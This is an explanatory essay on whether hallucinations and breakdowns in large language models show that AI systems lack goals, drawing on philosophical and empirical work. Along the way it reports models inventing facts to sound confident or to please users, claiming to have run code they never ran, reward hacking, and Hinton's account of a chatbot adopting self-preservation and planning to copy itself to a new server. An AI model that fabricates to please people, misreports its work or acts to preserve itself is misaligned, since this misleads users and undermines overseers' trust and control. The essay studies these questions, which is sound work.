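# Do hallucinations and breakdowns show that AI systems have no goals?

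## The question and what counts as a goal

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it is false in ways that surprise people. Models have cited court cases and books that don't exist, and reported on programs that never ran. They also repeat errors they corrected one sentence earlier, and lose track of long tasks. *Hallucination* is the common, though flawed, term for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

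Some readers conclude from these failures that AI systems have no goals. They argue that nothing with goals would fail in these ways, because anything that wanted the right answer would check, hesitate, or stop. A more philosophical version of the argument is based on absurd answers to absurd questions, but the simpler version is the one that appears in popular writing.

Oliver Bown states the view clearly in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, an essay for the MIT Press Reader. Bown, who writes about machines and creativity at the University of New South Wales, asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". The model produced "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The second half is wrong but not random, because it is the title of a different paper on evolution. Bown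 objects to the word "hallucination" because it implies that the model's other output is checked against the facts. On his account, nothing in the model checks a statement against the world, so everything it produces is a hallucination, including true sentences. He writes that its world contains "no meaning relating to goals", and that although a user can type in a goal, GPT "does not share those goals".

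The wrong title does less work here than it seems to. If true and false answers come out of the same process, the false ones are no better evidence about goals than the true ones, and Bown's case rests on his description of the process. That description dates from GPT-4, and Bown himself saw it starting to slip: a version that wrote code, ran it and adapted its next step to the result showed, he thought, how thin the gap might be wearing. ADSEI's *Hallucinations all the way down* hedges less. People imagine that a chatbot is trying to be accurate and now and then messes up, and for the author that picture is itself the mistake. (A friend's chatbot had just sent the author to a gluten-free restaurant where nothing was gluten-free apart from some of the alcohol.)

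Others see the same kind of error as evidence of an aim. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that hallucinations "reveal both a limitation and a misalignment". A lawyer who drafts a brief cites real precedents and never writes that he doesn't know the case law. A model that doesn't know the precedents therefore gets closer to a lawyer's text by inventing citations than by admitting ignorance, and training on text prediction reinforces that closeness. On this reading, the model tries to sound like a confident lawyer, while the user wants a usable brief. A footnote weakens the claim considerably by allowing that the machinery shaped by training might be a motivation to imitate people, sixteen motivations that add up to imitation, or something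 for which "motivations" is the wrong word. That leaves a disposition that nobody intended, and the two camps disagree about whether such a disposition amounts to a goal.

### How developers make a model and how people use it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with more than 100 experts on its writing team, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In *pre-training*, software cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's *weights*, the strengths of the connections in its network, to make the next prediction a little better. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The *training objective*, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down, is prediction accuracy at this stage.

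After pre-training, a model does little but continue text. In *post-training*, developers reward answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as solutions to maths problems or working code. Each method adds a training objective to the original one, so "it only predicts the next word" describes how a current chatbot produces text better than it describes what training selected for. Rewards also make *reward hacking* possible, which means getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Developers now train many models to write out a *chain of thought*, the working that comes before the answer.

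When someone types a question, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. Software picks one, not necessarily the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, note that ChatGPT can choose at random among the top candidates, which gives its writing a more human variety. The same question can therefore get different answers. Each answer is a *sample*, one of many outputs the model could produce for that input. Repeated sampling shows whether an error is stable. The part of a system's error that recurs in every sample is its *bias*, the part that changes is its *variance*, and *error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

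Models can write in many voices, so it helps to distinguish the *character*, meaning the speaker or persona that appears in a conversation, from the model that produces it. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this distinction to explain why an instruction to admit ignorance may fail. The model produces a lawyer who would say "I don't know" if he didn't know a precedent, but the lawyer in the text does know the precedents, so he never says it. This is a conjecture about mechanism from mid-2025 and shouldn't be treated as a permanent rule. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, counts hallucinations among the failures that have become less common, though the safety report itself still lists producing text without false statements, at very high reliability, among the things general-purpose AI cannot do.

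An *agent* extends the loop beyond text. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or open a web page. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He takes "goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. Either a user or another model may set the goal.

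### What "goal" can mean

Willison's "goal" is a stopping condition, which is very different from the kind of goal Bown denies, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between senses of the word. A training objective belongs to the process that made the model and need not appear anywhere in the model itself. Bown correctly notes that biological fitness is an outcome of evolution and not a goal, yet evolution produced animals that look for food. A process without goals can produce things that have them, so the simplicity of next-word prediction doesn't settle what a trained model pursues, if anything.

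A *goal* is an outcome that a system steers towards by different routes when circumstances change. Navigation software that finds a new way round a closed road has a goal in this sense, which does not require feeling or consciousness. An *instructed goal* is one in the system's current instructions. A *goal of its own* is one that the system pursues but that is not in those instructions. Willison accepts that agents have instructed goals but flatly denies that they form their own.

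It is not always easy to tell an instructed goal from a goal of the system's own. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told about a chatbot and its plans for survival. The chatbot had instructions to pursue its assigned aim at all costs, and material on how it might copy itself to a new server. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it must survive to do what people asked, and so will adopt survival as a goal without being told to. He may be right, but in this story survival was a means to an aim that somebody had written into the prompt, with an order to pursue it at all costs. A system that protected itself without such an order would be better evidence of a goal of its own.

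In the stronger sense of *desire*, a goal is a mental state that, together with beliefs, explains action. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting what a system will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Pantsar and Fabry stress that this can work whether or not the system has any. Bown's claim is most plausible when "goal" means desire. GPT-4 may well have cared nothing for Downing's bibliography, but that leaves open whether it was steering towards some outcome when it wrote the title.

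Researchers now have evidence of instructed goals from inside a model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) count something as a goal if the system commits to it before acting, can achieve it by different means, and keeps it active during execution. They gave a coding model prompts with two to four sub-tasks and looked for a signal of the upcoming sub-task in its attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. They found the signal in 122 heads. A description decoded from those heads matched the next operation about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90 per cent of the time at the indentation, three tokens before the operation began. When the researchers transplanted the signal from one programming language into another, the model carried out the same operation in the new syntax, with a mean success of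 about 87 per cent. The scores are somewhat generous because another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.

The model sustained the sub-goal in a way that is odd by human standards, because it seems to have carried no intention forward. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it frequently rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with the progress so far and works out again what remains. If they are right, a long or muddled context could disrupt the pursuit of a goal without any change in the model. They add that models of the size they studied do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet an obstacle, so the finding covers only part of what "steering" ought to mean.

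### Failing at a goal and lacking one

Losing a chess game doesn't show that a program wasn't playing to win. It may have faced a stronger opponent or missed a threat six moves deep. A program that picks legal moves at random can lose too, as can one built to lose, and the scoresheet records the same result for all three. The program playing to win differs from the random one in how it responds when the position changes. If one line of attack is closed off, it looks for another, while the random program goes on as before.

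A single loss therefore tells us little about a chess program's aims, but a pattern of losses tells us more. If a program repeatedly misses checkmate in one move, we have some reason to doubt that it is trying to checkmate, particularly if it finds harder moves elsewhere. Likewise, to infer from hallucinations that an AI system has no goals, we need to find some feature of the errors that a system struggling to reach a goal would not show.

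An AI system can make strange errors while pursuing a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a simple grid world where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target square. It succeeded every time. In other layouts, the researchers added goal-like objects that were useless for the task, and these systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. They suspect that associations from training, such as keys leading to progress in games, compete with the goal in the prompt. An observer who saw only the pointless detours might have concluded that the agent had no goal.

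A more sceptical position holds that attributing goals to a system has no objective basis. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how anyone could tell a tennis player who aims to win a match from one who aims to win it within a certain margin or time. The legal brief raises the same difficulty, because its invented precedents fit "sound like a lawyer" and "cite cases as a lawyer would" equally well. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name a model's goal precisely. It is less of a problem for the cruder question of whether the model is steering towards anything at all, which one can test by blocking one route and seeing whether the model finds another.

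Definitions can also settle the question too early. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's test of "functional intentionality", which scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and checks whether its goal stays stable under ambiguity and attempts at redirection. A system that breaks down halfway through a job therefore scores lower on intentionality by definition. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that most current systems react to prompts without stable goals across interactions, but it classifies goal persistence as a capability they lack. Stability could be part of having a goal or part of being good at pursuing one. Most people would say the second about a human who forgets an errand.

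### The dispute over "hallucination"

Pantsar and Fabry object to the word "hallucination". In psychology, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, which presupposes a conscious perceiver, and nothing suggests that a chatbot perceives. Producing text is also closer to action than to perception. They also reject "confabulation", which in psychology means a false account that someone gives without intent to deceive. In its memory-based sense, it concerns episodes from a person's own past, and a chatbot has none. They object to "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth, because it implies that the program has an agenda. They prefer "factually incorrect" or "wrong". The abstract of their paper, as published in *Synthese*, no longer includes confabulation in its list of popular metaphors.

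The word chosen for an AI error can imply an answer about the system's aims. "Hallucination" suggests a system that seeks the truth but whose senses have failed. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshit" because nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, which is already a claim about what the process is for. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes AI errors from the start as involving no intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) recommends its title word partly because it signals a lack of malice, whereas "fabrication" does not, yet about 40 per cent of researchers preferred "fabrication" in a survey cited by *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Plain "wrong" avoids these implications but doesn't answer the question about goals.

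"Hallucination" is too well established to drop, and the definition at the start does not imply that the system perceives anything. *Confabulation* is a useful term for arbitrary hallucinations, where asking again tends to give a different false answer. Usage varies, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* applies the term to the opposite case, errors that stay the same.

### Unable or not inclined

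The *If Anyone Builds It* page remarks in passing that AIs make things up because they "can't always notice or don't always care". These two explanations differ in whether the error is a *capability failure*, which occurs because the system cannot do the task, or reflects a *propensity*, which is what a system tends to do among the things it can do. If a model invents a citation because it cannot tell known cases from unknown ones, the error is a capability failure. If it could tell them apart and invented the citation anyway, the error is evidence about its propensities, which may or may not be goals.

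Unwillingness and inability are hard to tell apart because a model's abilities can be inconsistent. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. Several models did dramatically worse, even though they could evidently do the arithmetic. It would be strange to call that unwillingness, but "inability" is not quite right either.

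The evidence consists of nine cases, each of which bears on a different link in the inference. The first is a set of absurd answers about walking across the English Channel, which are used in the philosophical version of the argument. The second, three wrong birthdays, concerns the incentives of training, and the third, a paper credited to the wrong author, lets researchers examine the mechanism behind a false answer. The fourth, a model's claim to have run code, raises the question of lying. Loops in which a model writes the answer it has just rejected look most like a system in conflict with itself. A simulated vending business shows breakdown over long tasks, which is usually measured by the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Repeated sampling separates random errors from consistent ones, and a block-stacking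 experiment separates inability from lack of effort. The last case, a game-playing agent that runs past the coin, is included with models that cheat on tests as evidence on the other side, because those failures look like the competent pursuit of the wrong thing.

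## Walking across the English Channel: the argument from absurd answers

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe asking ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It answered that Dave Yeates set the record in 1975 by walking from Shakespeare Beach, near Dover, to Calais in about 5 hours and 2 minutes, and that such walks take place at low tide on the exposed seabed. They then asked whether the Channel can be crossed on foot. ChatGPT answered that it can't, because the Channel is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest point and mostly too deep to cross without swimming or a boat. It didn't withdraw the record or mention the contradiction.

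OpenAI released that version of ChatGPT in late 2022 and has replaced it many times since, so this exchange is not good evidence of how a current model would respond. People still use the argument based on it, though, and the argument would work equally well with any other sufficiently absurd answer.

Cappelen and Dever adapted the question from one the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had put to GPT-3, an even older model. Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "not just clueless but cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought it was babbling at random from a huge amount of absorbed text, with no concepts behind its answers. The absurdity matters to this verdict. If the program had given the wrong year for a real swim, most people would have called it misinformed, but an answer in which a man walks to Calais at low tide makes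 them wonder whether it understood the question at all.

### The argument and its companions

Cappelen and Dever reject the argument, but they state it fairly:

1. Genuine intentional states, such as believing, understanding and knowing, involve a degree of consistency, coherence and responsiveness to reality.
2. Language models frequently produce output that is inconsistent, incoherent and unresponsive to reality.
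3. Therefore, language models do not have genuine intentional states.

An "intentional" state, in the technical sense used here, is one that is about something, as the belief that it will rain is about the weather. Desires are intentional states too, so if the argument works, language models have no desires. They could still have goals in the thinner sense, as navigation software does, though few people would credit it with beliefs. The argument depends heavily on two vague words, "degree" and "frequently". Nobody's beliefs are fully consistent, so the conclusion follows only if models are more inconsistent than a believer can be.

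Two companion arguments have the same form. In one, Valmeekam and colleagues gave language models hundreds of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks on a table. The model that Cappelen and Dever call ChatGPT-3 produced a workable plan 1 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati concludes that such models don't plan at all. He says they do "universal approximate retrieval", loosely recalling text about plans and adapting it to the request. This works for planning how to make an apple pie, because such a plan is mostly a list of what one knows about apple pie. It fails for the block puzzles because there is little to recall and the hard part is finding the right order of moves.

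The other companion concerns fragile reasoning. ChatGPT could solve the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, one at a time, without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the grain. When Cappelen and Dever made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT gave the same laborious solution. When they added that the grain would eat the fox, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, it gave that solution again, then changed its plan each time they pointed out a problem. Berglund and colleagues found a related weakness, the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33 per cent of the reverse questions, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

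In all of these cases, critics use the failures as evidence about the successes. A critic who sees a model answer that the farmer needs seven trips in an enormous boat concludes that the model wasn't reasoning when it solved the original puzzle either. This is a stronger claim than saying that models are unreliable, and it needs some support beyond a count of errors.

### Too many errors, or errors of the wrong kind

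Cappelen and Dever call the basic mistake the *Performance-Existence Fallacy*, the belief that poor performance is evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. Children make things up, contradict themselves and walk away mid-conversation, yet nobody infers that they have no beliefs or desires. Adults remember events that never happened. Some adult irrationality even presupposes desires, because a person who keeps putting money into a failing investment must want something from it.

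As a general rule this goes too far, because poor performance can be evidence of a missing capacity. Cappelen and Dever concede this. In their example, an Olympic-class runner may sometimes take six minutes to run a mile, but if he never breaks ten minutes, the claim that he is Olympic-class is doubtful. They accept that there may be some threshold for minds as well, and insist only that ordinary people, including eight-year-olds, must be above it.

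The 1 per cent score on block puzzles is probably lower than we would accept from a child who can plan. Cappelen and Dever reply that such scores go out of date. In their informal trials, ChatGPT 3.5 already handled various simple block puzzles, though it still went wrong fairly soon. They also question the choice of tasks. An eight-year-old does very well at planning how to eat a chocolate bar, and the best human planner fails at a problem that takes longer than a lifetime to read. Models beat children on some sets of tasks and lose on others, so a critic who cites a low score still has to explain why that set of tasks should decide whether a model can plan.

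A critic may answer that the kind of error matters, rather than the number. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is "St. Louis" instead of Jefferson City has made an ordinary mistake. Someone who says "Moscow" is harder to understand, and if the answer is "grilled cheese sandwiches" or "only on Tuesdays", we stop believing that the person understood the question. Dave Yeates seems to belong with these last answers. Cappelen and Dever point out that people give such answers too. A boy who has just had his first helicopter ride may respond to the question about Missouri by announcing the ride. Their more useful point is that a bizarre answer loses its force once we can explain it. "Only on Tuesdays" makes sense if the speaker thought the question was about yoga classes.

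They offer an explanation of this sort for the Channel answer. The question assumes that somebody has walked across, so no direct answer can be correct. If ChatGPT has "a powerful compulsion to do what is asked of it", it will give a nonsensical answer rather than none. The absurd answer would then result from a goal, so it wouldn't be evidence against ChatGPT having one.

The follow-up question gives the suggestion some support. The program could say how wide and deep the Channel is, so ignorance of those facts doesn't explain why it invented Yeates. But a system that only continued familiar patterns of text would probably have given the same answers, since questions about records are usually followed by a name and a time, and questions about whether something is possible are usually followed by reasons. The exchange therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Varying the instructions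 is a better test, and Cappelen and Dever did this with the farmer's puzzle. When they told ChatGPT to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the big boat and crossed once. It had been able to do the task all along, which is evidence against the view that nothing like reasoning was available to it.

Critics can also object that models fail at tasks that look easy. Someone who gets 3,477 plus 2,508 slightly wrong can still add, but someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 may not be able to. Reversing "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" looks as easy as adding 1 and 1. Cappelen and Dever answer with the hollow-mask illusion. People see the inside of a mask as a face that bulges outwards, but we don't conclude that they can't see. Human vision developed in a world of mostly convex objects, and the mask is an abnormal case. A model's training may likewise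 determine what is normal for it, which may differ from what is normal for us.

This is a reasonable hypothesis about some errors, but if any failure can be blamed on abnormal conditions after the event, no failure will count against a model. To test the hypothesis, somebody has to say in advance which conditions should be normal for a system with a given training history, and then check. Cappelen and Dever do intend some limits. They deny that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, had a mind, because it relied on a narrow trick and could respond only coarsely to what people typed.

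Cappelen and Dever argue against Kambhampati that a humble description of a process doesn't rule out a grander one. Kambhampati draws a comparison with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but actually stopped tapping its hoof when its trainer's posture changed. Cappelen and Dever imagine a Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching his colleagues' faces as he writes on the blackboard. If he can get from lemmas to new theorems this way, they say, at some point he is simply a mathematician with an unusual method. Retrieving talk about plans might likewise be a method of planning. That seems right in principle, but it applies only if the method still works when the plan has to change, which the block puzzles were supposed to test.

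### How far the comparison with people goes

People with some kinds of brain damage confabulate. They give detailed, sincere but false accounts of what they have been doing, and don't notice that these accounts conflict with what everyone around them can see. A patient who describes a business trip that never happened may still get up to look for the suitcase, or ask for lunch. Hofstadter's phrase "cluelessly clueless" describes this patient fairly well on the subject of the trip, yet the patient still wants things. So someone can invent a fluent story, be completely unaware of having invented it, and still have goals.

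But we know that the patient has goals because of everything else the patient does. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, similarly suggests that if we had only people's words to go on, we might explain them as moves in a conversational game, with no further purpose. We credit people with a richer set of desires because their words fit with much else that they do. ChatGPT 3.5 produced only text. The comparison with people therefore shows that we can't infer a lack of goals from absurd answers, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT 3.5 had any goals.

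Cappelen and Dever also offer a positive account of where a model's goals could come from. Philosophers usually explain the aims of things in two ways. The heart aims to circulate blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and an orange juicer aims to extract juice because its designers intended it to. Neither explanation fits ChatGPT, because it has no ancestors and its designers wrote the training program but didn't choose the resulting weights. Cappelen and Dever propose that training can give a model an aim, because it preserves weights that score well and alters those that score badly. They think ChatGPT came to aim at truth in this way, since most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to say true things.

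This may explain how a network acquires a function, but having a function isn't enough for having a goal. An orange juicer has a function, but it doesn't look for another way to get the juice when its blade jams. It is also doubtful that training favoured truth, because a false sentence in the right style can score well too. The philosopher Emma Borg argues that models answer to a norm of plausibility, and the record of Dave Yeates, with its name, year and time to the minute, is very plausible. Cappelen and Dever reply by pointing to what they said about human irrationality. That doesn't really answer Borg, because her claim is that models follow a different norm, not that they are too erratic to follow any.

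Their evidence from behaviour is mixed. They say that ChatGPT, given a chess position and told to choose between playing to win and playing to lose, can do so and play accordingly. If it kept to its choice whatever the opponent did, that would be steering in the sense that matters here, but they offer this only as an illustration and give no results. They also asked Claude what it wanted, and it listed five things, including maintaining coherence in dialogue. This is weak evidence, because a system that had learned from human text would probably produce such a list whether or not the wants were real.

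### Why instability matters more than error

*Interpretationism* is the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well, assuming it acts rationally. Its most prominent defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance is the best-known version. The theory doesn't require consciousness or a particular kind of brain. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by ascribing them to it.

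Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. To desire something is to be inclined to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be inclined to do what would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an interpreter has to ascribe beliefs and desires together and can't check them one at a time.

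This theory can easily account for error. If a woman carries an umbrella all day in bright sunshine, a false belief about the weather and an ordinary desire to stay dry explain what she does. Her behaviour could make sense even if she were wrong about almost everything. Now suppose that she opens the umbrella in her kitchen, closes it when she steps out into a downpour, and does the reverse the next day, though nothing she has been told has changed. We could invent a new belief and desire for each occasion, but they wouldn't help us predict the next one, so an interpretationist has no reason to ascribe them. The inconsistency of her behaviour, rather than any false belief, threatens the ascription.

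Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good enough explanation is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that didn't occur. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as appealing to gravity, but it gives worse predictions about apples in other situations. When someone buys coffee, however, "she wants coffee" is the better explanation, because an account in terms of cell biology would be vastly more complicated without being accurate enough to justify the added complexity.

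By this standard models sometimes do well. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a new name for that person and state true facts from which they could guess who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The easiest explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre, and this also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. They count this as some evidence that GPT-4 has intentions, for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true, but add that establishing how reliable the behaviour is would take much more work.

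Frankish had similar success with Balzac's wedding. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a fan called Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author married. All the answers were consistent with Berdychiv. Anyone who assumed ChatGPT believed Balzac married there could have predicted roughly how the conversation would go. But in another trial, with slightly different questions, it answered that Balzac married in Paris.

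That second trial is a small example of what Goldstein and Levinstein call potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to a single end. This is a problem for interpretationists, but also for philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations that have the right effects. They too will hesitate to call something a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour consistently across prompts. Repeated sampling can measure how unstable models are. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive, but they suggest two ways to resolve the problem.

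### A new agent for every session

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest, conceding more to the objection, that each session with a model creates a separate agent. If someone asks GPT-4 for poetry on Monday and for a game of chess on Tuesday, the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Differences between sessions are then no more puzzling than differences between people. The answers "Berdychiv" and "Paris" could express the beliefs of two agents who disagree.

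The suggestion fits the way people use these systems, and if it is right, a model should be reasonably coherent within a session. Economic games provide some evidence for this. Mei and colleagues had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can form plans that allow for other players. The text about receiving an offer might also have nudged the later numbers upwards, and we can't tell from a single shift of this kind which explanation is right.

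The Channel case is a problem for the suggestion because both answers came consecutively in one session. To keep the suggestion, we would have to say that the agent who believed in Dave Yeates ceased to exist when the next question arrived. But we ascribed beliefs and desires in order to predict later answers, and an agent that lasts for a single answer doesn't help with that. A defender could instead say that other sessions contain a coherent agent but this one did not. This seems to me the better reply, since it makes having goals a matter of degree that varies with the conversation.

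The suggestion also leaves little room for a goal that the model brings to all its sessions without anyone asking, since every agent would begin and end with its session. The chess player's wish to win comes from the user's request, so it is an instructed goal.

### One aim behind all the answers

Goldstein and Levinstein's bolder suggestion is that there is no deep instability. The model may have one constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because different things please different people. On this view, the model doesn't always say what it believes, and unstable output is a sign of lying. Developers do reward models for answers that human raters prefer, which is an independent reason to take this view seriously.

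It fits the Channel exchange, in which the model gave the user a record when asked for one and then supported the same user's apparent doubt about the whole idea. But it would fit nearly any other answer too. If the model had refused to name a record, we could say that it was pleasing a user who valued honesty. If we infer an aim from whatever the model does, that aim explains no more than saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground.

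We can test the claim that a model aims to please if we decide what would please the user before looking at the output. Suppose a user says that she wants to hear about false assumptions in her questions and that an invented record would annoy her. If the model can say, when asked directly, that nobody can walk across the Channel, it has the relevant knowledge. A model that aimed to please her should then stop inventing walkers. If it kept inventing them, that would count against the aim, or at least against the model pursuing it competently. Another test is to reword a question without changing what the user wants, since a model that aims to please has no reason to change its answer. The word problems about kiwis are therefore awkward for the theory. Mentioning that some of the fruit was small leads to a wrong total, which doesn't please anyone who asks for a sum.

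So an aim to please could explain some of the variation between answers, and experiments can find out how much it leaves unexplained. But examples of flattery alone can't confirm the aim, because a model that had merely learned how agreeable people write would produce them too.

Frankish defends a related view with a much more modest aim. He argues that models have many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He sees no grounds for saying that a model wants to inform or advise people, because it has no needs that doing so would meet. A chess computer likewise doesn't enjoy the game or hope for a prize, yet we can predict its moves well by supposing that it wants to play chess.

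The chat game has an advantage over the vaguer aim of pleasing people because it has rules, so a model can play it badly. "Dave Yeates" was a bad move because it broke the rule about truth. Frankish admits that models often break that rule, and that some of their replies are so incoherent that they "defy intentional interpretation". He thinks treating models as having beliefs is still justified, since a chatbot that nobody could treat that way would be useless. But then the case for the single desire is no stronger than the case for treating the model's conversation as a whole as rational, and where parts of the conversation can't be treated as rational, the desire to play doesn't explain them either. The goal is also minimal. By Frankish's own account, he includes it because the beliefs need some desire to go with them, and he chose the least demanding one that would do.

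### Model, character or conversation

All this assumes that we know what is supposed to have the goal. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose that we think of a chatbot as playing a part. We can then say that the character "knows" or "thinks" something without claiming that the underlying model has the human traits these words usually imply. In their simpler metaphor the chatbot plays a single character, while in a subtler one it is a "superposition of simulacra", a range of possible characters that are all compatible with the conversation so far.

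*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) explains why the range of characters is needed. Because sampling is partly random, a dialogue does not start with one well-defined character. The conversation narrows the range as it goes on, but more than one character may remain possible at any point. This can explain the two answers about the Channel. A question about the record for walking across suits a knowledgeable character in a world where people make such crossings, while a question about whether the walk is possible suits someone explaining basic geography. The model wrote a speaker to suit each question, so no single speaker had to believe both answers, and the model need not have believed either.

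It also means that a false statement can arise in several ways. The model may fill a gap with something that sounds right, as it seems to have done with Yeates. The character may sincerely repeat a falsehood that was common in the training text. Or the model may be writing a character who lies, as a novelist does. The words could be identical in all three cases, but only the last involves anyone, even a fictional character, who intends to deceive.

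Cappelen and Dever object that role-play is a sophisticated mental act. An actor has to intend to play the part and have beliefs about how to play it, so explaining away Claude's belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain as role-play would mean attributing to Claude a whole set of hidden beliefs about acting. This would be a good objection if Shanahan and colleagues meant that there was an actor behind the character who planned the performance. But they present role-play as a metaphor, and a system can produce a character without intending to, just as a weather simulation produces storms without intending anything. The objection does show that the metaphor can't settle whether the model has goals. Even if the familiar goals belong to the character, we still don't know what goals, if any, the system producing the character has.

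The distinction matters in practice when a chatbot talks about its own wishes. If it says it wants to preserve itself, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* treats that as "mere" role play. The desire belongs to the character, and a different prompt could produce a character without it. This is a good reason not to take such statements at face value, but a weaker reason to ignore what a system does when it can run programs, because a character's goal can still have effects if the system acts on it.

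Frankish raises the question of ownership in a footnote. "GPT-4" might mean the abstract model, which can't cause anything by itself, a copy of it running on a particular server, or the short-lived activity of that copy during one chat. He assumes the running copy for the sake of argument, but allows that there might be a case for the chat. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favors the chat. He argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He compares them to the people in the television series *Severance*, whose memories of work and home are surgically separated.

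Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers's account of what we are talking to concentrates on the mechanics of conversation and says too little about experience. That may be fair, but it doesn't affect the question of goals, because steering towards an outcome doesn't require experience. Chalmers has a more pressing problem, which Goldstein and Levinstein also faced. Suppose a model says in one conversation both that Dave Yeates walked across the Channel and that 21 miles of water make this impossible. On Chalmers's account, both answers belong to a single quasi-agent, which therefore contradicts itself. On the role-play account, they may have come from two different characters.

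How long a goal lasts should also depend on which of the three candidates it belongs to. A character's goal should disappear when the character changes, even halfway through a conversation. A conversation's goal should survive a change of character but not the start of a new chat. A model's goal should appear across conversations, whatever character the model is playing and whatever the user has asked for. The Channel exchange is one conversation with one old model, so it can provide some evidence about the speaker's coherence but almost none about whether the model itself has goals.

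## Three wrong birthdays: why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

These answers are more plausible than a walk to Calais. Each is a date in the requested format, and anyone who saw only one would probably believe it. Together they are a clear case of confabulation, since asking again produced a different false answer. The instruction makes them harder to excuse, because a person who didn't know and wanted to do as asked would have said they didn't know.

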